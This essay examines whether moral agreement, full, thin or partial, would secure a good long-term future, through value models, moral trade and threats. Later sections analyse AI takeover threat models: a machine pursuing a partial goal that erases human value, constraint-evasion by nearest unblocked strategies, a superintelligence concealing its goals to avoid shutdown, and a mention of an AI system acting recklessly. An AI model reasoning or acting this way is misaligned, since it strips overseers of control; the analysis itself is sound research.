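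To make the second question precise, he and Moorhouse define a scale in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. Human extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, roughly what we would get if things went better than in 99.99% of cases, has a value of 1. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two. If a guaranteed future is as good as a 30% chance of the best one and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. A future is near-best if its value is above 0.9.

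MacAskill thinks our chance of avoiding catastrophe is above 80%, but that the future we would then get is worth less than 10% of the best one. Taking these figures as exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the best future's value to the expected value of ours. Making the future as good as possible whenever we avoid catastrophe would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The figures are rough guesses, and he admits that improving the future may be harder than protecting it. But if they are anywhere near right, a moral agreement could prevent every catastrophe and we could still lose most of the value the future could have had.

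### Where agreement runs out

Hedonists and preference theorists agree about curing malaria because health is useful on both views, but they would disagree once they could redesign people's lives. Forethought imagines two such groups each listing improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with easily curable diseases, followed by extreme poverty. Eventually an item on one list would rule out what the other group considers the best future. More powerful technology would bring us to that point sooner, because we would finish the shared items faster.

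Many disagreements could remain after everyone was healthy and free. One is in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose we have to choose between 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each and a trillion people with a wellbeing of 2 each, where a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it. On the total view, we add up everyone's wellbeing, so the larger population is twice as good. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, and subtracts value if it is below that level. If the level is 5, the smaller population is worth 950 billion and the larger one is worth minus 3 trillion. Nobody in either population has to be ill, oppressed or in pain, so agreeing about suffering, health and freedom doesn't help us choose.

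If digital minds matter morally and we treat them as software that people own, their lives might be much worse than they could have been. If we give them votes, they might soon outvote us and decide how to run society, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask whether we should settle other stars or leave them as a nature preserve, and whether a universe of identical, perfectly happy people would be missing anything. They think there is often no safe option that would lead to a great future on most reasonable moral views.

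Agents who agree on a few moral points can still disagree about how much each one matters. For example, two agents who both value freedom and think suffering is bad may disagree about whether to let people choose lives that include a lot of pain. An agent whose only moral belief was that suffering is bad might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

### Value as a product

These disagreements would matter less if each mistake cost us only a little. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity:

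V = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ, where each factor is between 0 and 1.

If the future's value is ten factors multiplied together and we score 0.8 on each, the future is worth 0.8^10, or about 11% of the maximum. If its value were the average of the factors, the future would be worth 80%. A single low score does even more damage. MacAskill gives the example of six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 1 would make the product 0.71.

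Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider what happens if chance determines each factor, with every score between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 3.4%. To apply the same model to thin convergence, suppose there are ten factors, and agreement gives a perfect score on three while chance determines the other seven. The average value is then 1/2^7, or 0.8%. That is eight times better than if chance determined all ten, but we would still lose more than 99% of the possible value.

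The arithmetic is right, but value may not work like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to the life of someone who has everything except freedom from chronic pain or severe depression. Such a life can be worth a great deal even if it falls far short of the best lives, which suggests that the value of the future lies somewhere between the product of the factors and their average. The factors may also be correlated. A society that thinks carefully enough to get population ethics right is probably more likely to treat digital minds well. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the average future is worth a sixth of the maximum, or 17%, compared with 3% if the factors are independent. An agreement to keep thinking carefully might therefore do more for the future than an agreement on three conclusions.

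*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a blog post, objects that the model has no negative values, although it is easy to imagine a future worse than extinction. For example, people might spread suffering wildlife across the universe. The objection is good, and it makes thin convergence look more valuable. If a future contains more misery than happiness, making it larger makes it worse, so it matters most that happiness outweighs misery. Agents who shared only an aversion to suffering would have a reason to work toward this.

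### Demanding and easily satisfied views

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" that agents with only a few shared values might create. In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. People bargain instead of fighting wars, science keeps advancing safely, animals suffer very little, and the Earth is a natural paradise.

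On an easily satisfied moral view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing", common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the future can get. On a demanding view, which they call "fussy", only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and common-sense utopia isn't among them. As an illustration, they give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on views that set an upper limit on how good the future can be, and 0.0001 on a view with no limit.

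Most of this gap comes from scale. If twice as many happy people are always twice as good, we would need to use nearly everything we can reach. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. We would also need to use those galaxies well, because some ways of using matter and energy probably create far more value than others.

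Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with an upper limit on value are demanding too, although such a limit could let us come close to the best future with far fewer resources. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilizations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. Over such a small part, the curve relating contribution to value is almost a straight line, even if it eventually flattens, so doubling what we contribute nearly doubles its value.

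If the limit applies only to what humanity contributes, the result depends on how we combine good and bad things. Suppose we limit the total good and the total bad equally, then subtract the bad from the good. If happy people around one star bring the good more than halfway to its limit, equally intense misery around one star does the same for the bad. A civilization that settled happy people around every star it could reach, but allowed that much misery around one of them, would then achieve less than half of the possible value.

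We could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. The resulting view is easily satisfied, but it has a strange implication. A future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally intense misery would be no better than extinction, but adding a single common-sense utopia would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the easily satisfied views are probably wrong.

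This is a good argument against that formula, but demanding views have strange implications too. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction is a hundred times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Very few people would hope for the gamble. MacAskill notes that a person can consistently think a gamble is better and still think it would be wrong to impose it on others. That removes some of the strangeness, but someone who would be horrified to learn that we had got the gamble instead still has a reason to reject the demanding view.

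Some easily satisfied views don't depend on a formula. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who wants her own part of the universe to be as she likes it and the rest to avoid anything she finds morally repugnant. He thinks such views are harder to defend than they first seem, but not hopeless. This person would need strangers elsewhere to share only a few of her moral beliefs, as long as those beliefs ruled out what she finds repugnant. Moorhouse also warns against thinking of a future as barren because it is worth a tiny fraction of the best one. The people in common-sense utopia would be just as happy whether the best future was slightly better or ten thousand times better.

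### When one value is missing

Someone who would be content with common-sense utopia can still worry about which values the agents don't share. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that losing a single value can make the future worthless. Besides the mind that never gets bored, he imagines one that wants the feelings we enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it hasn't. He also imagines an agent with all our values except concern for conscious experience. It might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such an agent is possible.

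Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not dislike repetition, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. Someone who has just moved to a city and wants the best possible dinner should try several restaurants, but should eventually go back to the best one every night. Most people would get tired of that restaurant, because they want some novelty for its own sake.

*In Praise of Boredom* argues that some human values could be lost without ruining the future, but that losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness, the three it ranks first, would remove most of the future's value. It adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these three. So agreement on a few values could help a lot if they were the right ones. Suffering, health and freedom overlap with sympathy but leave out boredom. And even if an alien were a good friend, we might not trust it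 to design the whole future.

An agent's power makes the missing values matter more, because a powerful agent can sacrifice any amount of something it doesn't value to get slightly more of what it does. Suppose a good life is the product of health, freedom and companionship, and 12 units of resources are available, each of which buys one unit of any of them. People start with one unit of each, and nine units are unused. A machine that values only the product of health and freedom takes over:

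| Stage | Health | Freedom | Companionship | Value to the machine | Value to us |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The machine uses the spare resources | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 30.25 | 30.25 |
| It takes nearly all the resources for companionship | 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 35.94 | 0.36 |
| It takes the rest | 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| What we would have chosen | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

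While there are spare resources, the machine makes our lives thirty times better, and we might conclude that it shares our values. It then destroys everything we care about to increase its own score by about a fifth.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models the general problem with a person who cares about several features of the world and an agent with limited resources whose reward depends on only some of them. It identifies exactly when endless optimization makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. It also finds that the person can do better by including every feature in the reward or by updating the reward over time. In the example, someone who could add companionship to the machine's goal before it ran out of spare resources would avoid the disaster.

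Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result about agents with a fixed goal that concerns only outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its goal contains an impractically large amount of information about what we want. They have in mind cases where nearly all possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to us, which is plausible if the agent can rearrange matter however it likes. They compare a robot that moves at random, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent robot that has a random goal and rearranges the world to achieve it. Limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can produce good results even if its goal is flawed. Three shared moral points would supply very little of the information needed to avoid catastrophe without such a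 limit.

These results don't imply that every difference in values is ruinous. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a wiki page, points out that small changes usually have small effects, though reversing what an agent wants would produce the worst outcome. In the example, suppose the machine maximizes health × freedom × companionship^*w*, where *w* is the weight it gives companionship. It then divides the resources in proportion to the weights. If *w* is 0.5, we get 86% of the best possible value, and if *w* is 0.1, we get 29%. We lose everything only when *w* is 0. Carlsmith notes that defenders of the fragility argument need to say more about when a slightly wrong goal stops being a good guide to the right one. The example suggests that leaving a value out is much worse than misjudging its importance. Thin convergence allows agents to leave out every value beyond the few they share, which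 makes it a poor basis for trusting a powerful optimizer.

### A shared constraint against killing

Agents could avoid many of these dangers without sharing our ideals. If every superintelligence firmly refused to kill people, most ways for AI to cause human extinction would disappear, and we could keep debating population ethics. With MacAskill's figures, removing a 20% risk of catastrophe adds only 0.02 to the expected value of the future. For someone who thinks the resulting future is worth 0.8, removing the risk adds 0.16.

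It may also be easier to give a machine a good enough constraint than a good enough ideal. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts the fragility argument for an AI's long-term goals but thinks an AI with strange motives can be safe if it rejects dangerous actions. Its idea of killing need not match ours in every imaginable case, as long as it refuses to kill in the cases it actually meets.

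The constraint would have to apply to the machine's own actions. A machine that wanted to minimize killings might lock everyone up to stop us from killing one another. The constraint would also have to cover more than killing. Carlsmith acknowledges the worry that an agent will respond to a rule by looking for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the most similar plan that the rule allows. A paperclip maximizer that won't kill anyone might sterilize us, take all the farmland, or build another machine that is willing to kill. It might also keep us alive in misery. To prevent catastrophe as MacAskill defines it, the machine would also have to refuse to take control from us, whether directly or through other agents. We would still want it to care about suffering.

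The more the machine could gain by breaking the constraint, the stronger the constraint needs to be. Suppose a paperclip maximizer treats each killing as equivalent to losing a billion paperclips. Killing all 8 billion of us would then count as losing 8 × 10^18 paperclips. The machine would spare us if it expected to gain 10^17 paperclips by killing us, but not if it expected to gain 10^20, and it might expect far more than that if we were the only obstacle between it and other galaxies. No fixed penalty is safe if the possible gain has no limit. Either the machine must want only a limited amount, or it must refuse to kill for any number of paperclips. Similarly, Carlsmith's list of what affects whether an AI goes rogue includes not only its aversion to rogue actions but also how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how much it wants power and how much it fears failure. A machine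 that is content with what it can get peacefully needs a weaker constraint.

An absolute refusal to kill is difficult to define because almost everything a machine does, even driving a lorry, carries some risk to life. If it refused every risk, it could do almost nothing. If it accepted any risk below one in a million, it could divide a deadly plan into a million steps that each fell just under the limit, with a 63% chance that at least one would kill someone. The limit would therefore have to apply to whole plans, including everything the machine expects to do later.

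The constraint must also be extremely reliable, since a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose a superintelligence meets a million opportunities to seize power by killing people, and has an independent one in ten million chance of giving in to each. The chance that it gives in at least once is about 10%. To reduce that to one in a thousand, its chance of giving in to each opportunity would have to be one in a billion. Nobody can safely test this by giving it a real chance to take over the world, so its developers would have to rely on its behaviour in safer situations carrying over.

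Finally, the machine must keep the constraint as it becomes more powerful, so refusing to kill has to be one of its final goals and not just a way to avoid being switched off. Even then, it may have to interpret the goal in new cases, such as deciding whether freezing people indefinitely or replacing them with copies counts as killing. Its answer could fit its own definition and still appal us.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make their successors safe. He notes that current systems often behave well in unfamiliar situations, and that an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it makes mistakes no person would make. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on machines smarter than us, with strange motives, to turn down opportunities for power. Mythos 5's reckless actions show that current systems don't follow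 even ordinary rules as reliably as a superintelligence would need to follow a rule against taking power.

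## Why agreement among only some of the powerful would not secure a good future

Partial convergence is agreement among only some of the agents who hold power. Suppose that after long reflection one person in a hundred comes to see what is right and wants to do it, while the rest pursue their own interests or some mistaken ideal. This minority would lose every vote, but they would still own things that other people want, which they could trade for some of what they care about.

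In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if only a narrow range of futures is great, agreement among some of the powerful is the most likely route to one. They think this minority could be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

### What a minority could buy

A multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar could end up with most of them, even though he has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because nearly every owner would rather have his money. People can trade for moral reasons too. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

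Suppose that most people want a common-sense utopia and would be content with one galaxy, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the utilitarians started with a claim to 1% of everything and couldn't trade, they would get 1% of what they wanted. But if they could trade their share of the Milky Way for the majority's claims to the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach, they could get nearly everything they wanted, and the majority would lose nothing it valued.

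People can also share resources instead of dividing them. Suppose one group cares only about bliss, another cares only about wisdom, and each controls half of all resources. If they use their halves separately, each gets 50% of what it could have had with all the resources. If they create people who are both very happy and very wise, each might get 90%. MacAskill and Moorhouse call something that satisfies two views at once a "hybrid good".

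A small group can sometimes buy hybrid goods from a large one. Suppose 1% of people want digital minds to have good lives, and the other 99% see these minds only as workers. If treating the workers well costs their owners a tenth of what they produce, the 1% could spend all their resources to secure good treatment in almost a tenth of the economy. If it costs only a hundredth, they could cover almost the whole economy.

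Opposing sides can also do better by compromising than by fighting for control. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, racing against animal welfarists, who want to remove the suffering in it. The winner will control the first artificial general intelligence and, through it, the future. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each. The ecologists care more about big animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, so the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and each side might value this outcome at 60.

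The weaker side can also gain from a deal. In another of Tomasik's examples, the welfarists have only a 20% chance of winning. He applies the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would expect from fighting. He supposes that if the welfarists get *w*, the ecologists can get 100 − *w*²/100, so the deal maximizes (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*²/100 − 80). The welfarists end up with about 33 instead of 20, and the ecologists with about 89 instead of 80.

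Tomasik admits that such bargains reflect how much power each party has, not what is fair. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* replies that unequal gains may be acceptable if everyone's resources grow enormously. That is a good reply for people who want a comfortable life, but not for people who want as much of the universe as possible to go well.

### When both sides want everything

The trade over the Milky Way works because the majority doesn't much care about other galaxies. Suppose instead that the majority wants as many shrines to itself as possible, and that twice as many shrines are always twice as good. The utilitarians value happiness in the same way. Neither side will then give up a galaxy for little in return, and the same resources can't serve both goals well. A group with 1% of the resources will therefore get about 1% of the value it could get with all of them.

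Tomasik makes the same concession about a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer. If the first has twice the power of the second, they could split everything two to one, but neither would prefer this to a fight in which its chance of winning matched its share. They gain from a deal only if their goals overlap or they need different materials. For example, if staples could have paperclips inside them, the staple maximizer could offer to put some there in return for more than a third of the resources. Or one side might want planets for their iron while the other wants stars for their energy.

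People with similar ideals may have the least to offer each other. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy both, whereas either of them could trade with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of bliss have the same problem. Being nearly right about morality therefore doesn't make someone a good trading partner for those who are exactly right.

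Much depends on how many people come to want things without limit. One hopeful argument is that wealth will make people generous, because selfish wants are easier to satisfy than altruistic ones. Suppose a woman values another pound spent on herself at 100/*x* once she has spent £*x* on herself, and always values a pound given to others at 0.001. She will spend £100,000 on herself and give away the rest, which is 90% of a £1 million fortune and 99.99% of a £1 billion one.

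MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument has some force, but today's billionaires don't behave like this woman. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of those earnings. Selfish wants can also be unlimited. Someone might want to collect as many galaxies as possible, or to have more monuments than a rival. Great wealth could then turn many people into the agents who are hardest to trade with.

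The essay's rough guess is that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people whose wants grow in proportion to resources. With one altruist in a thousand, that is 1%. The altruists would also have to agree with one another about what is good, which they don't at present.

People who care about the distant future tend to save more, which might increase their share of the world's wealth. If their wealth grew by 3% a year and everyone else's by 1%, a group that started with 1% of the total would own half after about 234 years. But patient people may be saving for selfish or misguided purposes, and someone may settle the main questions about the future long before then.

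A better reply relies on what Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls moral public goods, things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of 1,000 people has one unit to spend, and gets a value of 1 from spending it on herself and 0.01 from every unit that anyone spends on ending factory farming. Acting alone, each will spend her unit on herself. If all 1,000 agree to spend their units on ending factory farming, each gets 10 instead of 1, even though all of them are mostly selfish and none has a limit to her selfish wants. One person who owned all 1,000 units would get 1,000 from spending them on himself and only 10 from spending them on ending factory farming. So this kind of bargain needs many people with power who care at least a little about the same thing.

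### Threats

Trade between people with different values also gives them a reason to threaten one another. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't mind it, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays her. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage if harms matter more than benefits. Suppose people spend 98% of all resources on good things and 2% on carrying out threats, and each unit of harm counts a hundred times as much as a unit of good. The total value of the future is then 98 − 200 = −102, whereas it would be 96 if harms and benefits counted equally. With the hundredfold weight, the future becomes worse than nothing once threats take up about 1% of resources.

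A weight of 100 is high. Allowing for uncertainty between moral views, MacAskill estimates that bad things like suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things like happiness. At 10 times, the future in the example would still be worth 78. But terrible things might take fewer resources to produce than wonderful ones, and someone who wanted to frighten Bob would look for the most efficient way to do what he hates most. If a unit of resources could produce ten times as much harm as good, a moral weight of 10 would bring the total back to −102.

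Intelligent agents would often settle before anyone carried out a threat. But a victim may refuse to give in, to discourage other threats, when the threatener has already committed to carrying hers out. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so even if every threat were settled, they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

Laws against blackmail would help, but it's hard to say exactly what they should forbid. It is illegal to demand money by threatening violence, but not to ask for money by saying you will be sad without it, even if your sadness would distress the other person. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would accept a law that reliably stopped the worst threats. They also say they haven't studied the subject closely and that few people write about it publicly, partly because spreading the idea could make threats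 more common.

### Which moral views do well out of trade

How good the future would be after all this trading depends on which moral view is right. For each main type of view, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether we would get a future worth more than half of the best feasible one. The answer depends on whether there is a limit to how good a future can be, how much harms count, and whether the limit applies to the good minus the bad or the good and the bad each have their own limit.

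| The correct moral view | If people carry out threats with a small but real share of resources | If nobody can carry out such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a limit; we subtract bad from good first; harms don't count much more | Probably great | Probably great |
| Value has a limit; we subtract bad from good first; harms count much more | Probably not great | Probably great |
| Good and bad have separate limits of similar size | Worth nothing at best, since we would probably reach both limits | Probably great |
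| Good has a limit; bad has none, or a far larger one | Probably worse than extinction | Probably great |
| Value has no limit; harms don't count much more | Uncertain, and unlikely to be great unless other people's goals fit well with the right one | Great only if the goals fit well together |
| Value has no limit; harms count much more | Probably not great | Great only if the goals fit well together |

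In three of the four cases where good has a limit, a good future depends on preventing threats, so MacAskill and Moorhouse would make real sacrifices to prevent them. They also recommend setting aside a small part of the universe for people whose moral views are easy to satisfy, since even that small part could give those people a near-best future.

The table is less encouraging than it looks, because trade works best if an easily satisfied view is correct, and the two authors think such views are probably wrong. On the demanding views they find more plausible, the minority gets little more than its own share.

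### What could prevent the trades

Trade among the powerful won't help if none of them holds the right moral view. Suppose one person in a thousand holds it and people gain power at random. A dictator would have a 0.1% chance of holding it. If 100 people shared power, the chance that at least one of them held it would be about 10%, and with 10,000 people it would be over 99.9%.

However, the average share of power in the right hands is 0.1% in all three cases. If value were proportional to that share, we would expect as much value from a dictator as from 10,000 people sharing power. Spreading power helps because a small share held for certain can, through trade, produce much more value than a small chance of holding everything. *How to make the future better*, an essay by MacAskill, says that if a dictator has bad values, there is no one else to trade with. In practice, a dictator would probably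 also be worse than a person picked at random, since ruthless people are more likely to seize power.

Spreading power among more people also creates more conflict. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerful people for reaching a near-best future is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen living people do. The estimate leaves out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness.

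People who are sure their moral views are right may conclude that they should seek power. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have very little. On their illustrative figures, this would improve the future by about one part in a million. They think most people could do more good by reducing the risk of catastrophe or improving everyone's future, if moral agreement is possible at all. As they note, the argument doesn't apply to people who are already extremely powerful, whose ambitions matter most.

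Majorities can also forbid what a minority values most, because a vote counts how many people object to something but not how much anyone wants it. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which matter little to most people but a great deal to some. MacAskill says that, from a hedonist's point of view, these may be among the best goods money can buy. A future majority might similarly ban the creation of artificial minds because it found them creepy, leaving the utilitarians in the Milky Way example with nothing to fill their galaxies.

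Early decisions are another danger. According to *How to make the future better*, the first country or company to use the resources of the solar system might get a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth from the Sun. It could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority without fighting anyone, and would then have little reason to bargain.

But waiting has drawbacks too. Most people today have many selfish wants that money would satisfy, so they might sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply now, but they won't once they are rich enough to start collecting galaxies. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* adds that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, just as nobody will sell you insurance against a lightning strike that has already happened. People who bargain early know less about what they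 will want after reflection, so the best early deals would divide up claims without dictating how anyone must use them.

### The estimate

MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the expected value of the future, if we survive, is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments about trade, then lowered it to 5–10% after studying them further. In his summary for Forethought, he credits partial convergence and trade with keeping the estimate comfortably above 1%, but he sets aside the risk of futures full of suffering, which he calls "a big caveat".

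This estimate is one person's judgement. It reflects how much hope he places in moral trade after thinking hard about it, and how far from the best future he thinks it would leave us. It also assumes that we avoid catastrophe, including a permanent takeover by AI. He gives us an 80% chance of doing so, so if we count catastrophes as worth nothing, the estimate falls to 4% to 8%.

### A superintelligence with no need to trade

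The orthogonality thesis allows a worse case than any of these, in which the only agent with power hasn't converged at all. Suppose every human being agrees on a complete and correct morality and is eager to act on it, but a single superintelligence wants only paperclips and controls everything. Human agreement wouldn't secure a good future, because we would have no power to bring one about and nothing to offer the superintelligence in exchange for it.

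The coin collector needs money because he can't just take the coins. A machine that can take whatever serves its goals doesn't have to buy it, just as a much stronger party in the repeated game has no reason to keep its agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out the possibility of people with the right morality winning by force, because they see no reason to think that being right makes anyone more likely to win.

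Tomasik's case for compromise gives the best answer, which is to make the deal before anyone has won. Suppose the machine values galaxies in proportion to their number and has a 90% chance of defeating us. If it fights, it can expect 18 billion of the 20 billion galaxies. If we let it have all of them except the Milky Way, it is certain to get nearly 2 billion more. We swap a 10% chance of survival for a guaranteed galaxy, which on an easily satisfied moral view is close to the best we could hope for. The machine should accept as long as our chance of beating it is more than about one in 20 billion.

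So the machine's indifference to us wouldn't by itself make war the better choice for it. The machine would soon be strong enough to make us keep our side of the bargain, but it might not keep its own, because it could take the last galaxy once it had the other 20 billion. Tomasik acknowledges that his trades need reliable ways to make and maintain agreements, and that these are much harder to get if one faction controls everything and no longer faces opposition. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, but people dealing with the machine itself would still need a way to check its commitments.

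The machine may also want to avoid negotiating. To ask for a deal, it would have to reveal that it wants paperclips and might fight us for them, and we might then switch it off. A machine whose goal gave it increasing returns to resources would rather gamble than split them. Tomasik's example is an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. It values half of all matter only a quarter as much as all of it, so it prefers a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare.

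Even if the machine kept its deal with humans, it would have almost all the galaxies, so humans who had agreed on a demanding morality would get very little of what they wanted.

There might instead be several superintelligences, some of them moral. The others would then have a reason to bargain, and the moral ones might have enough power to protect us. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI systems that converged on the right morality could bring about a near-best future themselves, so the agents who agree don't have to be human. But the outcome would then depend on what values people give their machines and how much power each machine gets. If some superintelligences cared about us and others didn't, the others could also threaten the ones that cared by mistreating us.

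Humans have the most bargaining power before anyone builds a superintelligence, because they still control the money, the computers and the power stations. If they all agreed on values by then, no faction would have a reason to rush for fear of another's values. They could refuse to build a superintelligence until they knew how to give it their goals. An agreement reached afterwards would need the machine's consent.
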